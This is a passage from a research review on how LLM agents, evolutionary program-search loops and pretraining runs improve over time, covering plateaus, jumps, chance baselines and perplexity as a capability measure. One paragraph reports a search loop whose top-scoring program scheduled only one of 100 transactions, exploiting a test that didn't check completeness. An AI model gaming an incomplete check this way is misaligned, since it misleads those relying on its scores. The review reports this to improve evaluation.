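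Replacing the full record with notes made the results worse. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 60.0% on AIME with its own critiques and full history, 56.7% with one system for compressing the history, and 50.0% with a version of Dynamic Cheatsheet. With 30 problems in the test, the two compressed versions solved one and three fewer problems than the full history. Scores on a coding test were also lower with compression. Tu and colleagues suggest that compression may discard useful intermediate reasoning.

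In *SynAct* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026), a stronger language model acts as the expert and writes the notes. The agent attempts each training task eight times. The system then looks for decisions where different choices led to different outcomes, and the expert turns the most important of them into a rule of two to four lines. At test time the agent first works without the rule. If it fails in the way the rule is meant to prevent, it gets the rule and one more attempt.

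Liu and colleagues tested four models on four kinds of task, and accuracy improved in all 16 combinations. The average gain was 8.3 percentage points after one round of expert advice and 11.7 at the best of up to ten rounds. In the median combination, the first round provided 70% of the best gain. Picking the best round afterwards probably overstates the gain from later rounds, because accuracy without any rule varied by 3.4 to 8.5 points from one measurement to the next.

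Their comparisons also show that notes can reduce accuracy. ReasoningBank, which adds stored strategies to every attempt, lowered a small model's accuracy on database queries from 47.6% to 30.0%. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) addresses this problem by testing each new lesson on other cases, including ones the agent had already solved, before storing it permanently. An agent that skips such tests might have a flat learning curve because the effects of its good and bad notes cancel out.

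*Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (2025) reports a longer curve, for an agent that extracts reusable procedures from 2,851 recorded attempts. Its success rate was 15% at the start, 45% after 570 attempts, about 82% halfway through and 87.2% at the end. The rate rose by about 5 percentage points per hundred attempts at first, slightly less from then until the halfway point, and 0.4 in the second half. The curve has no initial plateau and levels off in the second half.

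### Small gains over 668 drawings

A large memory doesn't guarantee a large improvement, early or late. In *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing*, Wu and You (2026) had agents write Python programs that draw Chinese characters. Every agent got the same 668 items, starting with 135 components, followed by 533 full characters with increasing numbers of strokes. After each batch, usually 50 items, a person graded the drawings without knowing which agent had produced them. A separate copy of the model then updated the memory.

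The agent without memory succeeded on 32.8% of items at the first attempt. An agent with free-form notes succeeded on 37.4%, and one that also had a library of reusable drawing functions succeeded on 35.6%. Only the gain with notes alone was statistically significant. By the end, those notes were 5,111 lines long, and the library contained 251 functions.

All three agents did worse as the characters got harder, so their raw curves can't show whether they were learning. Comparing them batch by batch with the agent without memory removes much of this problem. The library's advantage grew by about 1.1 percentage points per batch, while the notes' advantage didn't grow. Over the last six batches, the success rates were 22.0% with the library, 16.7% with notes and 15.0% without memory. Functions that draw one component may become more useful when a character contains several, so the library's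 growing advantage may reflect the harder characters rather than accumulated experience. Wu and You also looked for this trend only after seeing the data.

### What might separate jumps from steady gains

The evidence for a single reusable trick is fairly strong in the Game of 24, because the run with an empty memory isolates the effect of saving and reusing work. The reason Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained so little is untested. Putting GPT-4o's program into Claude's memory would show whether Claude had failed to find the trick or would not use it even when it was available.

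Tu and colleagues tested how much improvement depends on what the feedback reveals. When they told models only whether each answer was right or wrong, the best average accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, reached 99.5%, compared with 81.0% when models critiqued their own answers and 80.0% with no feedback. After three wrong answers, a model can find the right one by elimination. On AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, elimination helps little, and right-or-wrong feedback gave 89.1%, compared with 82.2% for self-critique.

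Some of the gain comes from trying again. When Tu and colleagues told GPT-5 mini that every answer was wrong, its best accuracy on AIME was still 91.7%, compared with 93.3% with its own critiques. For the weaker o4-mini, the figures were 83.3% and 91.1%. In an experiment on household tasks in *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), most of the improvement didn't require outside feedback. Over the final 20 episodes, an agent with only a fixed task memory succeeded in 35%, one that also kept notes on its own attempts in 80%, and one that was also told the outcomes in 95%.

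But some failures come from missing knowledge, which retrying can't supply. Liu and colleagues found that three attempts with occasional expert corrections beat ten attempts with self-reflection in 14 of 16 combinations. Wu and You saw a larger effect when they told the agent with the function library how many strokes each character has, the coordinates where each stroke starts and ends, and how the strokes join. It succeeded on 47.2% of the last 250 items, compared with 22.8% for the same design without this information. These experiments all show that informative feedback increases the gain, but none measured whether it shortens a plateau.

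The idea that an agent needs several lessons together before its accuracy rises is still largely conjecture. FinCosmos shows that partial progress can accumulate while acceptance stays at zero, but nobody has removed notes from a successful agent one at a time to test whether it needs them all. Notes from a text adventure in *EvoTest* (2025) show how lessons could come to depend on each other. The player has to hand over an ID card to get a key, unlock a room, take a book, lock the room again and return the key. The game awards five points for the key and five for the book, so an incomplete set of notes can raise the score. If the game rewarded only the finished sequence, the score would stay at zero until the notes were complete.

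If lessons do have to combine, storing only those that help by themselves could prolong a plateau, because it would discard lessons that help only alongside others. *MemComposer* (2026) trains a model to choose which memories to use together, how many and in what order, instead of judging each memory separately.

Failed retrieval is the least tested explanation. Gallego reports that the large improvements occurred when the agent found and applied its notes, but doesn't measure how often it found them. If a note raises the score from 0 to 9.2 and the agent opens it half the time, the average is 4.6. Missed notes therefore lower the curve, but they create a jump only if something, such as a clearer file name, suddenly makes the note easier to find. Wu and You did measure how often the drawing agent used its library. It imported stored functions in 46% of the attempts they checked, and in 91%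 when it also had the stroke information.

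## Observations of search loops in which a language model revises solutions

A search loop usually works on one problem and carries solutions forward from one attempt to the next, whereas an agent that stores written lessons carries advice from one task to another. Google DeepMind used such loops in FunSearch, which found new mathematical constructions, and later in AlphaEvolve. Open-source versions such as OpenEvolve followed.

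Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, used OpenEvolve to write programs that help a planner find the lowest-cost sequence of actions, such as one for delivering packages. In each round, a language model receives a program from a pool, along with some of the best programs so far, and writes a revised version. An automatic test runs the planner with the new program on training tasks and gives a higher score if the planner needs less searching and less time. The new program enters the pool if it scores higher than the one it would replace. The pool is divided into three groups, called islands, which occasionally exchange their best programs.

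### A staircase without any learning

Plots of these searches usually show the best score so far, which rises only when a candidate beats every earlier one. The curve would therefore have plateaus and jumps even if the candidates were random guesses.

The number of steps to expect from guessing is easy to calculate. Suppose every candidate is an independent draw from the same distribution and no two scores tie. The t-th candidate is equally likely to hold any rank among the first t, so it sets a record with probability 1/t. The expected number of records in n draws, counting the first draw, is

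1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

For 100 draws, the expected number of records is about 5.2, of which only about 0.7 fall in the second half. The last column of the table gives the expected best score in standard deviations above the average candidate, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Draws so far | Expected records | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.54 |
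| 20 | 3.6 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 2.51 |

The first 20 draws produce about 74% of the gain, although the hundredth draw is as good on average as the first. Luck alone would therefore produce fast early progress followed by a long plateau. The best of 100 draws is also equally likely to be any of them, so half of all such searches find their best candidate after draw 50.

Many loops produce several candidates per round, or generation, which changes how many records to expect by chance. With ten candidates in each of 30 generations, chance alone would produce an average of about 6.3 records among the 300 candidates, but only about 4.0 generations that beat all earlier ones. The correct baseline depends on whether a study counts candidates or generations.

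### What recorded searches look like

In *Relay, Don't Route*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 60 searches of 100 generations each, ten for each pairing of two Qwen models with three tasks. The tasks were packing circles into a square, scheduling transactions and scheduling work for language-model servers. The median run had seven breakthroughs, meaning improvements on the best score so far. The baseline of 5.2 applies directly because each generation tested one candidate. The first 20 generations produced 76% of the total improvement with the cheaper model and 79% with the stronger one.

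A best-so-far curve has few steps in any case, so the small number of breakthroughs does little to support Luo and colleagues' conclusion that progress comes in discrete jumps. Seven breakthroughs is more than luck would typically give, but about 23% of random searches of this length would reach seven, so a single such run is weak evidence that the candidates improved. Half of 60 runs would be very unlikely to reach seven by chance. The loop therefore probably produced better candidates as it went on, although the early concentration of the gains is close to what random draws would give.

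Phung and colleagues report later breakthroughs from running the loop for 100 iterations in each of seven planning domains, using the language model Kimi K2.5. In every domain, most of the improvement came in the first five iterations, but the best program often appeared much later. It appeared at iteration 9 in one domain and at iteration 50 or later in the other six, including iteration 90 in Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) and iteration 99 in Transport.

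These late finds are only weak evidence of accumulated learning. If each candidate were a random draw, at least six of seven searches would find their best one that late about 7% of the time, and at least two would find it at iteration 90 or later about 17% of the time. The score also depends partly on running time, which can vary slightly between tests of the same program, so measurement noise might have produced some of the smaller late improvements.

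In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 15 language models on eight tasks, including finding short routes, writing prompts and discovering equations. Each model ran twice on each task, for 30 generations of ten candidates. Strong optimisers made frequent small gains, while weaker ones had occasional breakthroughs and then stagnated. How often a model set a new record explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as its ability to solve the task without a search.

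That comparison is partly circular, because the final score is the starting score plus the gains from all the records. A better measure is how often a revision beat the program it started from, and this also predicted the final score. Zhang and colleagues then had a model that was worse at refining produce some of the candidates. As its share rose, final scores fell sharply on a route problem and a packing problem, and less consistently on prompt writing. The researchers acknowledge that the replacement models may have differed in other ways, and all the models tested were older, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Still, these results are no reason to treat a rare, large step as a sign of a good search.

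### Searching compared with trying again

The most direct test of whether a loop builds on its earlier attempts is to compare it with the same number of independent attempts by the same model. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports such a comparison for programs that manage mobile networks. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals, all with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the same test. Prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals, while all three versions of the loop kept improving.

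*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger difference. The language model chose what a simulated agent observes and what it is rewarded for. On two grid-world tasks, 30 independent designs led to average success rates of 2.1% and 0.8%, whereas the designs from the loop reached 97% and 76%. Comparing an average with a best result exaggerates the gap, but even the best of the 30 independent designs did far worse than those from the loop.

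This advantage seems to require the test scores. In experiments on the code that surrounds a language-model agent, *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) found that candidates stayed poor when the search received no scores. Testing each candidate on a random part of the test set worked almost as well as using all of it.

Restarting a search discards its pool, so if the pool is valuable, continuing should beat starting again. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, tested this with three search methods on five tasks, running each method 40 times per task for 200 iterations. The best way to divide a fixed number of proposals among runs varied a great deal. With about 800 proposals for the server-scheduling task, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations, but OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. On this task, continuing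 from OpenEvolve's pool apparently helped less than starting again.

It is also hard to tell early which run to continue. Luo and colleagues ranked each group of ten runs by score at several points and compared these rankings with the final one. The correlation was only 0.28 after ten generations and 0.62 after 50.

### Why searches stall

A language model that repeatedly revises programs may keep proposing the same ones. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite revise small robot-control programs in chains of 300 revisions, accepting every valid revision regardless of quality. They compared the programs by structure, ignoring details such as whether the robot turns left or right. In 87% of the 150 chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different structures, while a conventional method that replaces random parts of the program produced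 about 143. Some chains ended up alternating between two programs.

Chains averaged 140 structures when the prompt asked for "exploratory modifications" and 1.7 when it asked for "a small mutation". The same models also explored more with reasoning switched on.

Repeating programs gives a search fewer chances to set a record. With a typical prompt, 300 revisions contained about 52 different programs. If an exact test gives the same program the same score every time, only the first appearance of each program can set a record, and the expected number of records from luck falls from 6.3 to 4.5. The effect may be weaker in real searches, because Gurkan and colleagues deliberately left out selection, which might push a search away from familiar programs, and used a very small programming language.

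A search can also stall because of the history it gives its model. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied searches for the equation that governs an oscillating object in *PACEvolve*. Most attempts fail, so records of failures soon fill the model's input, and the model tends to propose more ideas like the ones it sees there. Searches that didn't find a good equation early rarely found one later. Yan and colleagues suggest that the accumulated history holds such searches back, and that loops without a good way to return to an earlier state remain stuck.

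### Which remedies helped

*PACEvolve* tested three remedies, adding them one at a time. The first groups experiments by idea, summarises long histories and drops unpromising ideas. The second returns to an earlier state when progress slows. To decide when to do this, the program calculates what fraction of the remaining error each step removes,

R_t = (s_(t−1) − s_t)/(s_(t−1) − r),

where s_t is the lowest error so far and r is the target. It then updates a running average, m_t = βm_(t−1) + (1 − β)R_t, and goes back when m_t falls below a threshold. If β is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.1, for example, a search whose running average stands at 1 would go back after 22 iterations without progress. The third remedy lets a stalled island either go back or borrow from another island, depending on which has made more progress.

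Each version ran ten times for 1,000 iterations. Cleaning up the history improved the average and best results, but the worst runs stayed stuck. Adding backtracking eliminated those very poor runs but made the best ones slightly worse. Borrowing between islands then improved the average again. The full system's typical error and worst-run error were both about five times smaller than OpenEvolve's. With ten runs per version, the small differences are uncertain. The comparison uses final scores, so it doesn't show how much shorter the plateaus became.

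Changing models partway can help too. Luo and colleagues let a cheap model explore until its progress slowed, then gave a selection of its programs to a stronger model. This approach had the highest average score in 11 of 12 combinations of task and budget, though with only three runs each.

*LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) reports that a search for neural-network designs soon stagnated when the language model revised the design files directly. Giving the model less control over planning slowed the early gains but made the later ones larger. When the search also used its past results to choose what kind of change to try, improvement sped up in the later stages. This is closer to a real late acceleration than most of the other examples, because random draws alone would produce smaller and smaller expected gains.

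### When more feedback lowers the score

*Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model revised a prompt and the code that extracts the answer, using the results from one, three or five examples at a time. Every version made the same number of revisions, so those with larger batches saw more feedback in total. Yet one example per revision gave the best final accuracy on three of eight tasks, three examples on another three, and five on only two. On film recommendations, accuracy was 89% with one example and 81% with five.

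Larger batches often led to faster early gains and then a plateau. Longer records of each attempt also had mixed effects. In experiments with eight Atari games, feedback from longer stretches of play led to better programs than feedback after every action in four games and worse programs in the other four. The averages come from three runs per setting for the prompts and five for the games, so some individual rankings may be due to chance.

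More rounds of feedback don't guarantee improvement either. In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) had four coding agents design training data for a language model. After each attempt, the agent received the newly trained model's score and could revise the data. Each agent worked on six benchmarks, for a total of 24 runs. In 23 of them, the agent continued after reaching its best score. Of these, 18 ended with a lower score and five ended with the same score.

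None of the 23 could have ended above its own peak, because the peak is the highest score in the run. It is more useful to compare the runs with chance. The runs had a median of 4.5 valid attempts, so if every attempt were an independent draw, roughly four to eight of the 24 would end on a new best score, but only one did. A later attempt beat the first in 14 runs, compared with about 16 to 20 expected by chance. On average, the agents' revisions were no better than fresh attempts of equal quality, and perhaps slightly worse.

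This doesn't prove that the feedback did harm. Tied scores reduce the number of new records, and an agent that gives up after several failures usually ends below its peak. An agent can also submit an earlier model, so a poor final attempt doesn't necessarily lower its result.

### Telling a learned step from a lucky one

Scores plateaued and then jumped in one of Meng and colleagues' runs, in which Claude Code with Sonnet 5 tried to improve a model's performance on AIME, the mathematics competition. The first eight valid attempts scored at most 15%. The ninth scored 55%, the tenth almost 56%, and later ones between 47.5% and 56%. Each score came from 120 answers, so a rise of 40 percentage points is too large to be luck, and the later scores confirm that the new approach worked repeatedly.

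But the original model scored 30% without any extra training. The attempts during the plateau therefore made the model worse, and part of the jump came from no longer doing so. Meng and colleagues did not isolate which change was responsible. The agent may have learned from its eight failures or found a better recipe by chance, and one run isn't enough to tell which.

Other steps disappear when the program is tested again. Suppose 100 programs each have a true success rate of 60%, and a search tests each of them once on 25 problems. The highest score will be about 83%, and the curve will climb towards that figure although all the programs are equally good. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) reports a milder case, in which the scores of code-writing systems fell by 5–7% when the researchers averaged five tests instead of using one.

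A sudden jump in score can also come from a faulty test. In one of Oved and colleagues' tasks, programs had to schedule 100 transactions so that they finished quickly. One program scored more than four times as high as any earlier result by scheduling only one transaction, because the test didn't check that the schedule was complete. The search method that found this program produced such a program in two of its 40 runs. If those two runs scored about equally, the other 38 averaged around 3,900, which would rank the method last instead of first.

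Once a step has held up on a fresh test and someone has read the program, the best control is to rerun the search many times from the pool saved just before the step. Researchers would compare these reruns with independent attempts that start from the original program and get the whole budget the search had used. If most reruns soon reach the new score and the independent attempts rarely do, the step reflects accumulated progress. If the reruns also rarely reach it, the revision that produced the step came from luck, even if earlier improvements had made it possible.

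## Observations of large pretraining runs: sudden skills and smoothly falling loss

During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a large language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Its average loss usually falls smoothly, yet some skills appear within a short stretch of training. Both can happen if the average combines many skills that arrive at different times, because averaging can hide the individual jumps. Plotting only the best score so far can have the opposite effect and make random scores look like a series of jumps.

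### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a model learns indivisible pieces, such as facts or procedures, which they call quanta. At any moment, the model either has a piece or lacks it. They also suppose that the k-th most useful piece helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α + 1), and that models learn the pieces in order of usefulness.

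Suppose also that every piece lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it helps. Then, once a model has n pieces, its removable loss (the part that having every piece would eliminate) is roughly proportional to n^−α.

With α = 1, the first piece helps with 61% of predictions, the second with a quarter as many, and the third with a ninth as many. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the time needed to learn a piece may be inversely proportional to how often it helps. If the first piece takes 100 steps, the k-th would take 100k² steps.

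| Training steps | Pieces learned | Removable loss left | Drop caused by the latest piece, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 39% | 61 |
| 400 | 2 | 24% | 15 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 11% | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5.8% | 0.6 |
| 40,000 | 20 | 3.0% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.6% | 0.006 |

The early drops would be obvious on a plot, but the hundredth would be hard to notice because that piece helps with only about one prediction in 16,000. A test of that piece alone, however, would show complete failure for almost a million steps and then complete success.

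The average changes smoothly only if the pieces differ in frequency. If they were all equally common, the model would learn them at about the same time, and the average would jump too.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on a data set of 500 separate parity tasks. Each input contained a marker for the task and 100 random digits, three of which determined the answer. The most common task came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest, which appeared roughly once per batch of 20,000 examples. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, with the drops coming at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly, broadly in line with the predicted power law. The researchers had built the separate tasks and their frequencies into the data, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work but not that ordinary text has the same structure.

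They also assumed that a network learns each piece all at once. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) derived this sudden learning from gradient descent. In their setting, the correct output is a weighted sum of many functions, each depending on its own hidden direction in the input. Finding each direction requires a long search like the one described earlier for a single direction. They proved that a two-layer network makes almost no progress on a direction until shortly before a particular time, and has almost fully learned it shortly afterwards. As the number of inputs grows, this learning period shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the wait before it.

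If the p-th direction has strength p^−β, the network learns it after a time proportional to p^β, and the total loss falls as t^((1 − 2β)/β). With β = 1, the p-th direction takes p times as long to learn as the first and accounts for 1/p² as much of the loss. The third column of the table then applies unchanged, but the network learns the pieces at equal intervals instead of increasingly long ones.

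Ren and colleagues proved that the separate searches mostly don't interfere with one another, because a direction the network has learned no longer contributes to the error. Their proof requires perpendicular directions, normally distributed inputs and fresh examples at every step, and none of these conditions holds when training a language model on text.

How fast new pieces arrive is also uncertain. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model of Michaud and colleagues accurately predicts how loss falls with network size but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps. An alternative, the Domino model, gives the same exponent for network size and training steps, which implies that new pieces arrive at a steady rate. This seems closer to published results, though *Physics of Skill Learning* doesn't present it as a full description either.

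### What the loss on single tokens looks like

To test whether real language models fit the theory, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. Average loss followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.083 for all but the largest model. With that exponent, a model ten times as large has about 17% lower loss.

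On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but more often it improved at several. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics, calling a token monogenic if predicting it depends on a single piece of knowledge and polygenic if it depends on many that each help a little. The next word in a conversation between physicists might depend on grammar, the topic and a specific fact, so its loss could fall at several model sizes.

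The theory is hard to refute because a smooth curve for a token could come from many jumps too small to see or from gradual learning. The losses on individual tokens didn't form two separate groups, as they would if each token depended on one piece that a model either had or lacked. The tokens with sharp drops are good evidence that a smooth average can hide sudden changes across model sizes, but they don't establish that everything a language model learns comes in indivisible pieces.

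Some tokens also contributed far more to the average loss than others. Losses near zero were the most common but added little to the total. Much of the total came from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, meaning the model gave them a probability between about 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000.

### Sudden changes inside a single run

Some changes during training are large enough to show in the average loss. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports a visible bump in the loss curve early in the training of transformers with at least two layers. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before, formed during the same short period. Michaud and colleagues cite this as an example of a discrete transition during training.

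Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. A model that uses the preceding text well should predict the later token better. The difference rose quickly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. In terms of probability, the model went from giving the correct later token less than 1.16 times the probability it gave the correct earlier one to giving it about 1.5 times.

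One-layer transformers, which can't form ordinary induction heads, didn't show the change. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could match a token's predecessor, one-layer models showed the change too, and two-layer models showed it earlier. This is fairly strong evidence of a causal link between the heads and the ability in small models. In larger models, the evidence was mainly that the two appeared together.

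This change is probably visible in the average because repetition occurs in almost every kind of text. It resembles one of the first rows of the table. Most later skills are useful in far fewer places.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reported another visible drop, this time in training BERT models, which learn by filling in hidden words. Attention heads that specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object, emerged within a brief window as the loss fell steeply. The models' grammatical abilities improved afterwards.

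To test whether the heads mattered, Chen and colleagues added a penalty that discouraged this pattern of attention. Models trained under the penalty didn't develop the usual grammatical abilities. Suppressing the pattern only briefly, however, improved the finished model. The pattern therefore seems necessary for grammar, but it also competes with other useful things the model could learn, so training with a sharp drop in loss isn't always best.

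Some changes are too small to show in the average loss, so researchers have to break the average down to find them. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that breakthroughs occur frequently throughout training but are hidden when a single number summarises all the data. Their method, POLCA, groups examples whose losses change in similar ways during training.

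An example's total loss can hide changes in individual skills, because one example may depend on several of them. Suppose a training step makes a model better at carrying digits in addition but slightly worse at copying them. On a sum that needs both skills, the two effects may cancel out. POLCA therefore splits changes in loss by the direction in which the weights moved, so an improvement along one direction can be visible even if a deterioration along another offsets it.

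Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on artificial arithmetic and on English text, and found groups of examples that correspond to recognisable skills. This correspondence is the important part of the evidence, because any method that groups examples by when their loss falls will produce groups whose loss falls at about the same time, even if the examples have nothing else in common.

### Why the same skill arrives at different times

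A network's random starting weights can affect when it learns a skill. In the theory of Ren and colleagues, the time to learn a direction is inversely proportional to

a m^(k − 2),

where a is the direction's strength, k is its information exponent, and m is the starting overlap between the direction and the unit that will eventually learn it. If k = 4 and a lucky seed makes m 20% larger, the network learns the direction about 31% sooner. Chance can even reverse the order. A direction with 80% of another's strength comes first if its unit starts with at least 12% more overlap.

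In the experiment with 500 parity tasks, the curves against network size were noisier than those against the amount of data. Michaud and colleagues suspected that the starting weights influenced which tasks a network learned. They used the same seed for all the runs that varied the amount of data, so those curves may be less noisy than they would have been with different seeds.

This agrees with the two clusters of runs that Zhao, Qin and colleagues found among small transformers of the same size. Differences in timing also make an average over seeds misleading. If accuracy can start rising anywhere between steps 10,000 and 20,000, the average climbs for about 10,000 steps even if each run gains the skill within 500 steps. With only one run per model, a difference of 5,000 steps between two models could be due to chance alone.

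The average loss can still be quite repeatable from run to run. When the loss depends on thousands of small drops, some come early and others late, so the differences largely cancel out. This may be one reason developers can predict loss much more easily than they can predict when a given skill will appear.

Chance may matter less in ordinary pretraining than in tasks chosen because models learn them abruptly. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal et al., 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly consistent across seeds, though a few runs were clear outliers. Developers can hardly repeat their largest runs dozens of times, so how much chance affects those models is unknown.

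### Does a skill need a certain loss?

Pretraining loss might be a better guide to when a skill appears than training steps or model size. In 2024, Du and colleagues found that models made no progress on four tests until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. Models of different sizes began to improve at about the same loss.

The theory of quanta could explain this. If every model learns the same pieces in the same order, each value of the loss corresponds to a particular set of pieces. In the table, the model always learns the tenth piece as the removable loss falls to 5.8%, whether that takes a thousand steps or a million. The argument fails if models learn the pieces in different orders. It also fails if a model learns a missing piece in a later stage of training, because that stage doesn't change the loss recorded at the end of pretraining.

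OpenAI released unusually detailed figures in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity. Log-perplexity is the same as average next-token loss. It is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, as *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains. OpenAI calculated log-perplexity for 13 base models, which had finished pretraining but had no further training, using code from its own software that it had held out of training.

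The table combines figures from Huxiu's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which both summarise Pachocki's post. The middle column shows the geometric average probability corresponding to each loss.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
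| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| About 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, which Pachocki expects but does not specify |

Huxiu reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. When the loss reached about 0.76, solutions suddenly began to appear one after another in the company's internal messages.

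A small change in loss can have a large effect on the probability of a long text. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of a single correct token by only 16%. But log-probabilities add up across tokens, so the typical probability of a whole 100-token passage rises by a factor of about 3 million. A model's chance of solving a problem doesn't rise by the same factor, since a proof can take many forms and a model can check its work. Still, this effect is one more reason to expect complete success on long tasks to change faster than average loss.

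The sudden arrival of solutions also differs from a jump in a learning curve. Each of the 13 points is a separate finished model, and the models may differ in size, data and design. The product built on each one has also had its own further training. Nobody watched a single model begin to solve open problems as its loss fell from 0.80 to 0.76, so the threshold of 0.76 is the loss of the model in which researchers noticed the change. The change might have begun at a slightly higher loss, or have come mainly from something else that was new in that model.

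The thresholds were also identified only after the abilities had appeared. In a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 was at least announced in advance, but no ability was named, so it would be hard to tell whether the prediction had failed.

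Nobody knows the lowest loss any model could reach on this code, either. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list this among the difficulties Pachocki acknowledges. If this floor were 0.3, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed a quarter of the removable loss. If it were 0.6, the same fall would have removed almost half. The theory of quanta depends on this share, so we can't tell from the raw figures how much of the learnable structure a model has learned.

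### The faster fall in 2026

The loss of OpenAI's successive models began to fall much faster in early 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the published points. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.80 would take five years at the earlier rate and between eight and nine months at the later rate.

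The exact ratio depends on the fit. METR gives a range of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

On a plot against release dates, such a break looks much like the end of a plateau, but its cause may be ordinary. In an online comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This would fit a remark by OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research. gw presents this account as the default explanation, not as an established fact.

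No network in that story suddenly learns faster. A series of models can improve abruptly because engineers fixed a fault or a company got more computers, and neither cause is related to the plateaus in small networks.

Anthropic's figures support the idea that part of the pattern was specific to OpenAI. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had already been falling, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. The two companies measured loss on different data, so their values can't be compared directly.

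Part of OpenAI's plateau might come from the measurement. A post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer divides the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well has an 11% higher loss per token, so a loss of 0.91 would become 1.01. An uncorrected change like this could hide several years of progress at the earlier rate. The post also mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact, but calls this unlikely.

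### Equal loss and unequal ability

If OpenAI's figures are accurate, the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, even though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that loss alone determines ability. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that, apart from the larger size of GPT-4.5, almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models.

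Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same point in reply to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The article calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Techkoll reports from the same article that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in ability with almost no change in loss.

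This is partly true by definition, because two models built from the same base model have the same pretraining loss, however much further training one of them receives. It is still unclear how much of the progress in practice comes from outside pretraining.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this for 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text and code published after all the models' training data, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The measure of ability was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Ivanov then fitted a formula of the form

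ability = constant + b × log-perplexity + c × release date.

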